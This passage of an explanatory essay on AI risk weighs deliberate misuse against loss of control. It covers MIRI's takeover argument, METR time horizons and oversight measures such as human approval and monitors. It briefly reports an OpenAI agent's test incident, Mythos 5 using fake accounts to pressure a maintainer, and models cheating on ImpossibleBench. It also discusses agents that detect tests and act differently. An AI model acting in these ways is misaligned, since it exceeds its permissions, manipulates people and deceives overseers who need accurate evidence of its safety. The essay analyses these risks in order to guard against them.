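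In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the harmful purpose and can make up for the system's poor judgement. Someone who wants to defraud a company can choose the victim, ask a model for a convincing email and correct its mistakes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already seen cheap models make familiar attacks faster and more persistent. A model that understood people better might sometimes reduce this danger, because it could recognise a fraud and refuse to help. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a request for a persuasive email often gives a model no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. They would therefore rely more on defences elsewhere, such as email filters.

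The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, worries most about AI systems that keep acting despite human opposition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. A system that fought people for control would need all the abilities in the table at once. It would have to get and keep computing power, recover when people cut off its access, and predict what they would try next.

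A system would not have to do these things the way a person does. Wiener noted that Admiral Nelson could be bold because he had judged his opponents to be inexperienced, and that a game-playing machine could similarly learn an opponent's habits from past games. Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, shows that software can negotiate with people and anticipate their moves, at least within a game.

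MIRI expects weaker AI systems to combine subhuman and superhuman skills, so it would be wrong to dismiss the danger because a model makes silly mistakes. But uneven abilities matter more when people are trying to stop a system than when it causes harm by accident, because those people would look for its weak points and exploit them. One of OpenAI's agents mistook Hugging Face's lockout for an overloaded service, and a maintainer refused when Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure them. Neither case shows an AI system holding out for long against people who knew about it and were determined to stop it.

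The gap may not last. If METR's time horizon for public models kept doubling at its recent pace, it would grow from 27 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. Models would still succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, and those tasks would have checkable answers and no opponent. But with growth that fast, the absence of long campaigns so far is a poor guide to what systems will be able to do in a few years.

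### Negligence or loss of control

The words people use for an incident affect whom they blame and what they want changed. If the July attack was negligence, the remedy is to make OpenAI isolate and monitor its tests properly, and perhaps pay for the damage. If it was a loss of control, better isolation may not be enough, and people will also want evidence that agents would behave acceptably if the isolation failed. Mitchell describes a similar choice in The Yale Review. Lawmakers who see AI as a tool may regulate it like cars or medical devices, while those who fear a rogue agent with a humanlike drive for power may want to limit the computation used to train it.

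Both descriptions in each pair can be true, since a negligent company can lose control of an agent that has no humanlike desire for power. A regulator could treat AI as a product and still require tests of whether it will work around restrictions.

People who think agents are stupid and people who think they are clever have reason to want many of the same precautions. Whether an agent may misunderstand an order or understand it and look for a way around it, nobody should give it access to systems it doesn't need. In both cases, a person should approve any irreversible action beforehand, and monitors should raise the alarm while there is still time to switch the agent off.

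It also helps to give AI systems an accepted way to stop and ask for help, whether or not they think like people. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they ask permission and let people switch them off. *ImpossibleBench* tested a small practical version of this by letting models flag a faulty task for a person, which sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

How far developers can trust a safety test depends on which of the two views is right. If agents fail mainly because they misunderstand, developers can probably give more access to a model that does well on a wide range of realistic tests. If agents can recognise a test and behave differently in it, the same result is weaker evidence of safety, and developers need to keep monitoring the model after release and, where possible, examine its internal workings.
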